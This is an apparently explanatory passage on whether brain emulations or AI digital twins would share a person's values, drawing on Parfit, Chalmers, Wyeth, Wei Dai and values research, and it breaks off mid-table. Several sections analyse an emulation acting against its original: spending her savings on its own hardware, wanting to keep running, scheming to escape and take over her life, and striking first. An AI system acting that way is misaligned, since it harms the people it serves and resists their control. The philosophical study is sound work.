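Some critics object that even a perfect copy of a person's brain would lose the person's values, because values depend on the body. They argue that love and loyalty are useful to people because people need comfort, go hungry and can die, and that a program without such needs would soon care about other things. They add that a steady supply of alcohol or cocaine changes what a person cares about while the brain stays the same.

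The usual reply to the claim that values lie outside the brain is that people with radically different bodies, such as those paralysed from the neck down since birth, love their families as others do. Drugs work by changing the brain's activity, so their effects are not evidence that values lie elsewhere.

The reply shows that a person can love someone without having working limbs. It only partly answers the objection, because a paralysed person still has hormones, hunger and a dependence on other people, all of which an emulation might lack. However, the objection confuses the reasons humans evolved to love with the reasons Mara loves her father. Love may have helped her ancestors survive, but she would not stop loving him if she learned that she no longer needed food. An accurate emulation would start with that attachment, though a very different life might weaken it over the years.

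The stronger part of the objection is about the signals a brain normally receives from a body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), the first detailed map to join an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, found that motor neurons and hormone-releasing cells respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Long-range circuits link these local loops. If human bodies are at all similar, a brain cut off from such loops would be in a very abnormal state. Builders could simulate the missing signals, and Mandelbaum, despite his doubts, thinks that supplying a body is easy compared with copying a brain and "not a deep obstacle". He is probably right about limbs and eyes, but a heartbeat that quickens at bad news and hormones that keep someone awake afterwards may be harder to simulate accurately.

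### Testing and repairing an emulation

The first emulation of a person would almost certainly have faults, and its builders would want to find and correct them. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that doing so could be gravely wrong. In its example, a company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. Her early versions resemble a person dreaming or in psychosis, and may well be conscious. Once she can think clearly, the engineers test her values by deceiving her, for instance by making her believe she has escaped. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again.

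Most people would think it monstrous to treat a human being this way. Bradley and Saad see no excuse for treating an emulation that way either, if it has a mind that merits moral consideration. They want developers to delay such systems until they have dealt with these problems, though they do not say that an ethical method is impossible.

The same methods would be a poor way to obtain Mara's values in particular. Suppose that in a staged emergency, her emulation spends her savings on her father's care and leaves her bills unpaid. The engineers could not tell whether the emulation was faulty or Mara would have done the same, because scanning her brain would have destroyed it. If they adjusted the emulation until it paid the bills, they might remove something that came from her.

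## Whether a copy is the same person

Suppose the emulation remembers and wants everything that Mara did when the engineers scanned her, so it knows her bank password. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and their theories disagree about whether the emulation would be Mara or someone else. Even the right theory would not tell Mara whether to trust it, because people can change their values and remain who they are, and two people can care about the same things.

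### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. He uses the example of two new billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is still the same ball, though it looks different. The phrase "the same person" can mean either kind of identity. If Mara's sister says that their father has not been the same person since he retired, she means that he has changed, not that he has been replaced by a different man.

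When philosophers ask whether an emulation would be Mara, they are asking about numerical identity, which means being one and the same person. It determines whether Mara will be alive next year, who owns her house and who has to keep her promises. Sharing values, by contrast, is a kind of similarity, which comes in degrees and can hold among any number of people.

### The teletransporter

Parfit imagines a machine for travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it. The record goes to Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button, and he has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he died on Earth.

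Several years later he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. A new scanner has recorded his body without destroying it, and the copy is already on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. He talks to the copy on a screen, and the copy promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. When he pinches himself, the copy feels nothing. In this version it seems clear that there are two people, one of whom is about to die.

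But both times, the same kind of machine made the copy from the same kind of record. Anyone who thinks the traveller woke up on Mars the first time but not the second has to explain how destroying a body on Earth could make the man on Mars the same person as the traveller.

Scanning a brain in thin slices would be like the first version, because it destroys the original. A digital twin is more like the second, since Mara can talk to it, but it is nowhere near an exact copy.

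### One person becomes two

The puzzle also arises without copying. Some people have survived a stroke or injury that disabled one hemisphere of their brain. Parfit imagines that he is one of identical triplets, that each half of his brain can do everything the whole can, and that surgeons transplant one half into each of his brothers' bodies. Both men wake up with his memories and character, and each believes he is Parfit. The operation will probably never be possible, because nobody could divide the lower part of the brain without harming it, but Parfit thinks the case still helps show what people believe about survival.

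If the two men, Left and Right, were both Parfit, they would be the same person as each other. But they may live in different cities, and one may die while the other lives on. It would be arbitrary to say that Parfit is Left and not Right, because nothing relevant distinguishes them. The remaining possibility is that he is neither. Parfit argues that this also seems odd, because he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked.

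Emulations would make division routine, since anyone who can run a program can usually run it twice. Ten emulations of Mara could start the morning exactly alike, and by evening one might know that her father was ill while the other nine did not. By the same argument, the ten could not all be the same person as Mara.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a method of mind uploading, proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, that would divide the patient into three conscious minds. Surgeons would separate the brain's hemispheres and connect each to an artificial one, in the hope that the patient's consciousness would spread into it. They would then join the two artificial hemispheres, leaving one mind in each biological hemisphere and a third in the machine. The post compares this to an early embryo splitting into identical twins. It suggests asking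 whether what mattered to the patient has continued, instead of whether the patient has survived.

### What the main theories say

The table applies five well-known views to Mara's copies. It assumes that an accurate emulation would have a mind, which some philosophers deny.

| View | Emulation, after Mara's death | Emulation, while Mara lives | Twin made from her email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Mara, if the cause need not be the normal one | Not Mara | Not Mara |
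| Biological view (Olson) | Not Mara | Not Mara | Not Mara |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Mara | Not Mara | Not Mara, because it is too unlike her |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | Mara | One of two people who shared her body before the scan | Not Mara |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | About as good as survival, whoever it is | Not Mara, but still about as good as survival | Very little of what matters |

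The psychological view goes back to John Locke, who thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. Taken literally, this means Mara never did anything she has since forgotten. Parfit avoids this problem by defining two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an earlier desire. It is strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in nearly everyone's life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Mara at 60 may remember almost nothing about being 6, but she remembers yesterday, and yesterday she remembered the day before. On this view, the chain makes her the same person if it has the right kind of cause and does not branch.

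Supporters disagree about the right kind of cause. The strictest version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. Other versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit gives the example of a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted something just before the fall and afterwards tells him what it was. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His impression is accurate, but it comes from the companion's story, so it is not a memory. A twin that describes Mara's first day on the wards from an old email is at best in the climber's position. Even if any cause will do, her email supplies far fewer links than an ordinary night's sleep preserves. An accurate emulation would have nearly all of those links.

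The philosopher Eric Olson thinks this approach is mistaken, because people are animals. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) points out that a human animal is sitting in your chair and thinking. If you were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you couldn't know which one you were. The simpler view is that you are the animal. On this view, Mara would survive in an irreversible coma, and no emulation could be her, however much it remembered. Many people resist this when they imagine surgeons moving Mara's brain into another body, because she would seem to go with it. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) questions whether transferring information could move a human being into a computer. He also asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us there.

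Robert Nozick holds that a later person is you if they continue you more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. This fits most people's reactions to the teletransporter, since the copy has no rival when the body on Earth is gone. But it makes a person's existence depend on events elsewhere. Parfit develops a version of this objection from Bernard Williams. Suppose the traveller has woken up on Mars, and scientists on one of Jupiter's moons then build a second copy from the same record. If a person cannot survive as two people, the traveller ceases to exist at that moment, although nobody around him on Mars notices. The psychological view has the same difficulty, because it too forbids branching. On either view, a company could end Mara's existence by starting a second emulation of her in another building.

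David Lewis avoided this by counting differently. He thought of a person as stretched out through time, as a road is through space, and two roads can share the same stretch before they fork. On his view, Left and Right were always two people, and they shared a body and its thoughts until the operation. Nobody becomes two people, so the view is consistent with the logic of identity. But it also implies that the number of people now sitting at Mara's desk depends on what a company does next year. If she says "I will be alive on Friday", there may be two speakers, and the sentence may be true of only one of them. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but does not think it solves the problem.

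### Why identity might not matter

Parfit believes that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or separate self behind them. If so, someone who knows all these facts may have nothing left to discover by asking "Will it be me?" He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules did not cover restarting the club, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though nobody is missing any information.

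Parfit imagines surgeons replacing his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at 30. If they replace only a few, he wakes up with a new liking for acting. If they replace them all, nothing of him is left, and the person who wakes is just like Garbo. Many operations lie in between, each replacing slightly more cells than the last. It is hard to believe that at some point a few extra cells make the difference between his waking up and his death. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is no fact about whether the person who wakes would be him.

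He thinks the best description of his own division is that neither Left nor Right is him, but that this hardly matters. His argument uses a short formula:

PI = R + U

For Parfit, personal identity is relation R holding with only one future person, where R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. He imagines dividing into two people, Left and Right. He is related to Left exactly as he would have been if Right had never woken up, and that would have been ordinary survival. Right's existence takes nothing away from this relation, so most of the value of survival must lie in R. Parfit compares regarding division as death to refusing a drug that doubles one's lifespan. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run at the same time.

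A more general argument for the same conclusion is that if being the same person just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that they may matter because of what they add up to. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit answers with the example of a paralysed man whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his twin's healthy body. Some theories imply that the man would then cease to exist. But he would only have a different body below the neck, which he would not mind if he thought of it as a large transplant. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to refuse the operation and stay paralysed because of how people use a word.

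This is convincing about the head, because the brain that does the man's thinking survives. It is less convincing about an emulation, because the fact described by "Mara will not be there" would be that her brain had been cut into slices, and she might reasonably object to that whatever anyone called the result.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a related problem for people who hope to live on as uploads. If they think a person is only a pattern, they have to explain why they should want that pattern to survive. If they keep the ordinary view of identity, they have to explain how they could survive as an upload.

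Most copies would be only partly like their originals, which makes them closer to another of Parfit's cases, in which he imagines fusing with another person. Parfit loves Wagner and votes Socialist, while the other person hates Wagner and votes Conservative. Opposing desires of equal strength cancel out, leaving "a tone-deaf floating voter". A twin is a little like this, since it combines some of Mara's traits with the base model's tendencies. Parfit says the value to him of such a successor would depend on how closely he was connected to it and whether he approved of its features. He would welcome losing his laziness but dread losing his socialism. Someone who takes this view of copies has to ask what a particular copy cares about as well as who it is.

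### Chalmers on uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies these ideas to emulations and finds a good argument on each side. In the pessimistic argument, a scan leaves Dave unharmed and produces an upload called DigiDave. The man with the original body, BioDave, seems to have the better claim to Dave's friends and possessions, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see why destroying the body would make him Dave, so on this argument destructive uploading kills the person.

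An optimist could accept Nozick's view and say that DigiDave is Dave only if the original body is destroyed. Or they could say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive, but then both would be Dave even though they may already be thinking different thoughts. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the scan as a division, in which Dave survives as both without being identical to either. This leaves open whether DigiDave has an equal right to Dave's house.

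In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work. Dave is still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems different enough to end his life. If each stage is the same person as the one before, the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original. The surgeons could then shorten the process to a few hours or a few seconds. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

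One could object that small steps often add up to a large change, so Dave may survive to a lesser degree each month until he is gone. Chalmers answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this slowly kills people. The objection he finds stronger is that the intermediate stages may be what carries identity from one system to the next. A ship remains the same ship when its owners replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Some philosophers defend this middle position because each stage of a gradual replacement causes the next far more directly than a scan causes a copy.

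Uploading would not be a worthwhile form of survival if the upload had no experiences. To argue that it would have them, Chalmers imagines circuits gradually replacing the neurons of a person called Dave, whose consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have ended it. If it faded, Dave might see only in black and white and still sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because the thought experiment assumes that the circuits leave his behaviour the same. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that consciousness remains. Someone who holds that consciousness depends on living tissue would accept sudden loss or fading instead, so the argument makes that view less attractive without refuting it.

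Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He considers gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that it is a form of survival.

The closest he comes to discussing digital twins is when he considers rebuilding a person from records, such as their writings, video, medical scans and other people's memories of them. He thinks this should count as survival if ordinary uploading from a scan does. But he has in mind a superintelligent AI that uses the records to reconstruct something close to the working organisation of the person's brain. A company that puts Mara's email in a prompt doesn't reconstruct that organisation, so his argument doesn't support the claim that her twin is Mara.

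Philosophers remain divided on whether a copy is the same person. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. On the teletransporter, 38% favoured the view that the person survives and 31% the view that the person dies. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, just over half favoured the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and just over a quarter favoured the view that the person survives.

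### One person with two sets of values

Deciding whether a copy is the same person would not settle whether to trust it, because being the same person does not guarantee having the same values. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

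Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man she loved, and her husband is in a sense only his "later self", so he cannot release her. Talk of a "later self" describes a deep change within one life, and none of the usual theories of identity implies that there are literally two men. The husband is the same animal as the young man, a chain of memory and intention links them, and no one else is a candidate for being the same person. Yet he wanted to give the land away when he was young and now wants to keep it.

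Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that talk of successive selves creates more problems than it solves. If a promise binds only the self that makes it, the young man had no right to sign away an inheritance that would belong to his later self. The wife may also have changed in twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. She may not even be married, since the self she married is gone. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to him and not just to his socialism.

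These are good objections to the idea that the husband cannot release her. They also make the case a more useful test of identity and values, because they show how much of a person can stay the same when a central value reverses. An AI copy made from the young man's letters would give the land away and one made from the older man's letters would keep it, though each could be faithful to the same person at a different age.

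Psychological continuity does not guarantee shared values either. Parfit observes that he could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in continuity. He also imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. Each starts life with all the memories and aims of the one before, so continuity is never broken. But memories fade and aims change along the way, and the fiftieth in line, Quinquagesima, may have nothing left that distinguished the first, Eve, from anyone else. A long series of copies made from copies could end the same way.

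Connectedness is closer to what Mara needs, because a lasting desire counts as a connection. But if we only count connections, her love for her father is one among thousands, so an emulation that had lost it and kept everything else would still be very strongly connected to her.

### Two people with the same values

People can share values without being the same person. The copy on Mars and the dying man on Earth love the same woman and want to finish the same book, but they are two people, because one will be dead in a week and the other has forty years to live. Less exact agreement is common. Mara might ask an old friend to make medical decisions for her father because she and the friend agree about what makes a life worth prolonging, but no one would think they were the same person.

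Whether a copy is Mara therefore does not settle whether it shares her values. Identity is still some evidence, since most people wake up with the values they went to bed with. But those values last because people's brains preserve what they care about overnight. Her father's reason to trust an emulation therefore depends on whether it preserves the same things, not on whether it is Mara.

Whether the copy is the same person may still matter for values that refer to their holder. Mara wants to stay alive, for example, and a copy with that value may want to keep itself alive. The question also matters to a court deciding who owns her savings.

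### When people say someone has changed

Outside philosophy, people often connect identity with moral character. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols tested this in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). In one experiment, participants read about a man who had received a partial brain transplant after an accident. In different versions, the transplant left him unchanged or made him lose his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his old desires or his moral conscience. Participants were least inclined to call him the same person when he had lost his conscience. Losing his memories had a smaller effect, which is surprising if ordinary people share Locke's memory theory of identity.

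Imaginary transplants may not reveal much about how people react to someone they know. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols therefore questioned 248 relatives and other close companions of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages social and moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease is best known for memory loss, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. Respondents described the patient's symptoms and rated how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on perceived identity and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis the least. When the researchers analysed the symptoms together, moral change was the main predictor, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. Because the same respondents reported both the symptoms and the change in identity, those who felt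 estranged from a patient might have answered both sets of questions more harshly.

Whether people think someone is still the same person also depends on whether he changed for the better or the worse. Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) uses a story based on Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod going through his head. Some participants read that a kind man became cruel after the accident, and others that a cruel man became kind. They then considered a disagreement about whether he was still Phineas. Participants were more willing to say he was no longer Phineas when he had become cruel, although the two changes were equally large.

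If changing from kind to cruel ends a man's existence, the reverse change should too, because numerical identity should not depend on whether a change is for the better. Participants may have been judging likeness, as Mara's sister was when she spoke of their father. Or they may assume that people are good deep down, so that an improvement brings out the real person and a decline hides him. Either way, these experiments are evidence about how people use the words "same person", and they can't show whether an emulation would be Mara.

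Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading as survival once they have friends and relatives who have gone through it and behave normally. The studies of human patients suggest that moral character would weigh heavily in how Mara's family reacted to her emulation, although none of them involved a digital copy. If so, her relatives would probably notice quickly if the emulation became cold towards her father. They might be much slower to object if it gave up her loyalty to the hospital where she trained and sent the money to the poor abroad. Some might say that it was Mara at her best, even though it would be spending her money in a way she had not chosen.

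## When a copy's values refer to itself

An accurate emulation of Mara could have exactly her values and still try to take her house. Suppose a scanner could copy her brain without harming it, so that she and the emulation are both alive afterwards. Each thinks "I should keep the house", but each means a different owner by "I", and there is only one house. The emulation can't live in it but could sell it to pay for the computers it runs on.

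Self-regarding values cause this kind of conflict because they refer to whoever holds them. Impartial values, such as wanting fewer children to die of malaria, don't cause it, because Mara and the emulation would want the same outcome. She and the emulation can't both spend the same money, even if philosophers can dispute whether the emulation's "I" still refers to her. A scan that destroyed her brain would not prevent such conflicts if the company then ran two emulations of her.

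### One purchase, two verdicts

Suppose the emulation could spend some of Mara's savings on better hardware for itself. The hardware would benefit the emulation by 10 units, and the spending would harm Mara by 6. It would also harm the hospital where she trained by 1, because less money would be left for donations. Mara and the emulation care equally about the hospital. Each counts the effect on itself in full and multiplies the effect on the other by w, where 0 means not caring about the other at all and 1 means caring about the other as much as oneself. Because the emulation is accurate, both have the same w.

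Mara's score = −1 − 6 + 10w

Emulation's score = −1 + 10 − 6w

| w | Mara's score | Emulation's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | +9 |
| 0.5 | −2 | +6 |
| 1 | +3 | +3 |

Both apply the same rule, but Mara favours the purchase only if w is above 0.7, while the emulation favours it at every value in the table. The gap between their scores is 16 × (1 − w), so it is zero only when w is 1, where neither of them minds which one gets the benefit.

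A copy that cares a great deal about its original can still harm her. If the hardware were worth only 6.5 to the emulation, buying it would do more harm than good overall. An emulation with w = 0.9 would still barely favour the purchase, scoring it at +0.1, while Mara would score it at −1.15.

### What "me" points to

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, asks in *Where do selfish values come from?* how people can care specially about themselves when nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One reply compares "me" to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but if someone copies the number to another computer, it leads to whatever that computer stores in the same position. "Me" may likewise refer to whoever is thinking it, so when the emulation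 has the same thought, "me" would refer to the emulation.

Dai describes three designs for a selfish agent, and copying would affect each differently. The first values only its own experiences, so Mara would care about hers and the emulation about its own. The second starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. With this design, Mara and the emulation would stop caring about each other as soon as one saw the clinic ceiling and the other saw something else. The third has a fixed description of one individual built into its values. If that description fitted only the Mara with a human body, the emulation would still put that Mara first.

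People who value only their own experiences have a problem even before they are copied. A comment on Dai's post describes someone who is about to be copied and knows that one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, she may regard both as her future selves and hope that the chooser gives the other person the 2 units. But the chooser will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the 1 unit. She therefore has a reason to change her values before the scan or find a way to bind the chooser to what she wants now. Her sincere intentions before the scan are weak evidence of what either person will do afterwards.

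Dai also considers that someone might try to undo their selfishness, having decided that it was a mistake to let observations narrow their concern. If they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Dai does not know whether people should do this, keep their present selfish values, or accept being inconsistent.

### How much an emulation might care

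Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, distinguishes two claims about emulations. One, weak upload sufficiency, is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. He is confident of this, and expects that an emulation of a psychologically normal person, given a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, would want the original to survive and would try to protect her. He allows that mistreatment could change this, for example if someone ran the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane.

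Wyeth's reasons come largely from thinking about himself. He cares about his future selves roughly equally, whatever they are made of, and expects he would feel almost the same after a split. He also says he has never seen a solid argument against the claim. This is some evidence about him, but other people may feel differently, and nobody has yet been in the emulation's position.

Even if weak upload sufficiency is true, it protects Mara only against some harms. Suppose that w is 0.1 and that Mara would lose 1,000 if she were killed. If the emulation would gain 10 from her death and the hospital would lose 1, the emulation would score killing her at −91 and not kill her. But it would score the original hardware purchase at +8.4 and spend her savings.

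Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment between original and emulation is possible. Its most demanding form requires the emulation to act on the desires the original had before the scan and give its own welfare no special weight. Mara's emulation would then use her formula instead of its own. Even if she cared nothing about the emulation (w = 0), it would refuse the hardware for her sake.

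Wyeth thinks this claim is approximately true of some people but not others. Some emulations would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them almost as slaves in most circumstances. Others would not, and no law of nature makes people cooperate with their emulations. Even a devoted emulation would probably turn against its original under torture, though he thinks this need happen only rarely.

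Wyeth suggests that how well an emulation can satisfy a person's values depends largely on how self-regarding those values are. He wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and wants to solve them himself rather than have someone else do it. An emulation of him can satisfy this wish only if the wish can be "re-centred" on the emulation, so that its success counts as his. He expects this would work for him to a substantial degree, but says it can fail for people whose values are strongly self-regarding.

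Re-centring works best for goods that two people can have at once. If Wyeth's emulation proves a theorem, he can still prove others. But if Mara's wish for the house re-centres on her emulation, the emulation wants the house for itself and competes with her for it. She could avoid the conflict by counting its ownership as her own, but she would then have to live somewhere else.

### Wei Dai's questions

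In the discussion of his post, Wyeth said he would much rather see a model of himself become powerful than some alien system. Dai asked about people who want to be powerful or clever themselves and would get no satisfaction from a copy's success. He also asked about people at the other extreme, who would be happy for a benevolent AI unlike any of them to take charge.

Wyeth replied that he was proposing a way to prevent human extinction, and that it could succeed as long as some emulations worked out what they should want. This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but it does not directly address strongly self-regarding people or give them a reason to think that an emulation would serve them. It is also consistent with his view that an emulation is good enough for some people and not for others.

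Dai then asked how Wyeth could make sure that he would be uploaded, and why the first emulations would upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth admitted that he couldn't ensure it but would fight for it. He said that if he were among the first, he would probably next upload many rationalists (members of an online community interested in reasoning and the dangers of AI), and would not take sole control. Dai remained worried that power would corrupt the first emulations, or that careful reflection might lead to selfish values.

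Wyeth may well mean what he says, but so did the person who hoped, before being copied, that the chooser would give away the 2 units. The plan Wyeth describes in a reply to another commenter offers more protection. He would emulate more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against any who behaved badly. This doesn't depend on one emulation's goodwill, because the group would restrain its members as laws restrain strangers, even if none of them shared its original's values.

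### Cooperating without caring

Two copies might also treat each other well out of self-interest. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a game in which two people, kept apart, can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Suppose Mara and her emulation play, and each wants only money for itself.

| | Emulation leaves the $1,000 | Emulation takes it |
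|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 each | Mara $0, emulation $1,001,000 |
| Mara takes it | Mara $1,001,000, emulation $0 | $1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by taking the money whatever the other does, but both do better if both leave it. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it is rational to cooperate when both players know they will choose alike, as you and an exact replica of you would. Then either both leave the money or both take it, and leaving it is clearly better because each gets a million dollars.

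Lewis would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the players were. Nothing Mara does now can affect whether the emulation's choice brings her the million, so taking the $1,000 leaves her $1,000 richer either way. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, gives this advice.

Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis should have been persuaded by his own example. Leslie says that if he had an exact double in the other half of the universe, he could ensure that the double threw a stone by throwing one himself. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causing for getting things done. A defender of Lewis can answer that Mara's choice only reveals the emulation's choice, because both follow from the brain they had in common. Philosophers still disagree about which advice is right.

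The two kinds of advice can conflict even when the copy is inexact. Let p be the probability that the two players choose alike, whichever choice Mara makes. If she leaves the $1,000, she can expect p × $1,000,000. If she takes it, she can expect $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Leaving it has the higher expected value if p is above 0.5005. Lewis says that a very imperfect replica could meet this standard, and that even a pattern of bits in a computer might serve as a replica.

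A digital twin might therefore be good enough, but its overall accuracy would not be enough to show this. In the general case, Lewis averages two probabilities: that the players match if Mara takes the money, and that they match if she leaves it. A program that always left the money would often match her if she usually left it too. But the probability of a match would be 0 if she took the money and 1 if she left it, which average 0.5, so she could learn nothing from the program's choice about the consequences of hers.

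Neither side in this argument assumes that the players care about each other, so cooperation of this kind is not evidence of shared values. If Mara and the emulation both wanted all the money to go to the same malaria charity, the puzzle would disappear, because even a causal decision theorist would leave the $1,000 rather than deprive the charity of $1 million. Slight concern for the other player would also be enough, since with w above 0.001, the other's loss of $1 million outweighs the $1,000.

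The argument for cooperation also holds only if the two players face similar choices. If the emulation has Mara's bank password and she has no comparable power over it, she has no matching choice to make. Their different experiences would make their choices less alike over time.

### How the original treats the copy

Wyeth accepts that an emulation might scheme against its original if the original made it work constantly for no reward. It might try to escape and steal the original's life, which it would think of as its own. This could happen without any change in its values. Mara already regrets the extra shifts she accepts in December, and an accurate emulation of her would surely resent answering her letters day and night. If it never minded, that would be a reason to doubt its accuracy.

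Suppose the hardware in the earlier example would free the emulation from a miserable existence, and so is worth 100 to it instead of 10. The emulation would now favour the purchase even if w were 1, and Mara would favour it too if w were above 0.07. If she refused, either she cares very little about the emulation or she has not understood how bad its life is.

*your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much* argues that people are likely to misjudge what a copy will put up with. They imagine it as an idealised version of themselves, willing to sacrifice itself for the greater good, although they have never had to make such a sacrifice. The post takes an example from the fantasy novel *Mother of Learning*, in which a magician makes temporary duplicates of himself. The duplicates feel differently about being temporary once they are the ones about to vanish. A novel isn't evidence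 of how emulations would behave, but people do often mispredict their reactions to unfamiliar situations.

A commenter on the post argues that a copy with no money and no legal protection has a reason to take the original's place. The original and the copy both know this, and each can guess what the other is thinking, so each may want to attack first. Their similarity, which supports cooperation in Lewis's game, makes the suspicion worse here. The commenter suggests announcing the copy publicly and sharing legal rights with it. That seems sensible, because each would then have less to fear from the other and less to gain by attacking. The suspicion might never start if people cared about their copies almost as much as themselves.

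The original and the copy may also have less to fight over than the original expects. Another commenter observes that people think of what they have that a copy would want, such as a family, and forget the other lives they gave up to have it. Mara's emulation might leave her the house and take up the research she abandoned for clinical work.

### Which values survive copying

The table assumes that the emulation is accurate and that Mara is still alive.

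| What Mara wants | What the emulation wants | Where they could conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer children should die of malaria | The same | Only over how to achieve it |
| My father should be well cared for | The same, for the same man | Only over how to achieve it |
| I should not lie to patients | Not to lie to them itself | Rarely, since both can keep the rule |
| I should learn Italian | To learn Italian itself | Over time or money for lessons |
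| I should be the one my father confides in | To be that person itself | If he will confide in only one of them |
| I should keep the house | To have the house itself | Directly |
| I should stay alive | To keep running | If they need the same money, or one threatens the other |

Only the wishes about malaria and her father's care are the same for Mara and the emulation, because the same events would satisfy both of them. This is true of the wish about her father even though she would express it with the word "my", because she loves a particular man and would not transfer her concern to someone else who turned out to fit the description "my father" better. Wyeth similarly expects that he and his emulation would want to protect the same family and friends.

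The other wishes keep their wording, but in the emulation they refer to the emulation instead of Mara. This matters little for a rule against lying, since Mara would be glad for the emulation to follow it too. But the wish about the house, which protects Mara, becomes a wish to take something from her.

Mara least needs a copy to pursue the values that survive copying best. Wyeth concedes that a truly selfless effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as they can, might be served as well by an emulation of a like-minded friend as by their own. Mara could likewise entrust her malaria donations to any competent person who cared about malaria. She would have more trouble finding someone who wants her to keep her house as much as she does, and a copy of her brain would want that only if she was already the kind of person who, as a copy, would put her original first.

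## How copy and original grow apart

An accurate emulation of Mara would start with her values, even if it disagreed with her about the house from the first moment. The two would then have different experiences and might come to care about different things. This change in an agent's values over time is called value drift. Nobody has followed an emulation and its original through separate lives, so the best evidence about how Mara's own values might change comes from studies that question the same adults repeatedly over many years.

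### How stable adults' values are

*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reports on 270 people aged 20 to 28 who took Schwartz's values questionnaire three times, four years apart. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores for a value averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. The correlation between their first and last value scores averaged 0.44. It ranged from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction, and it was lower among the youngest generation (0.34) than among the baby boomers (0.47).

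*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) also summarises results from shorter studies, which help interpret the Dutch figures.

| Time between answers | Average correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.75 | Earlier work cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
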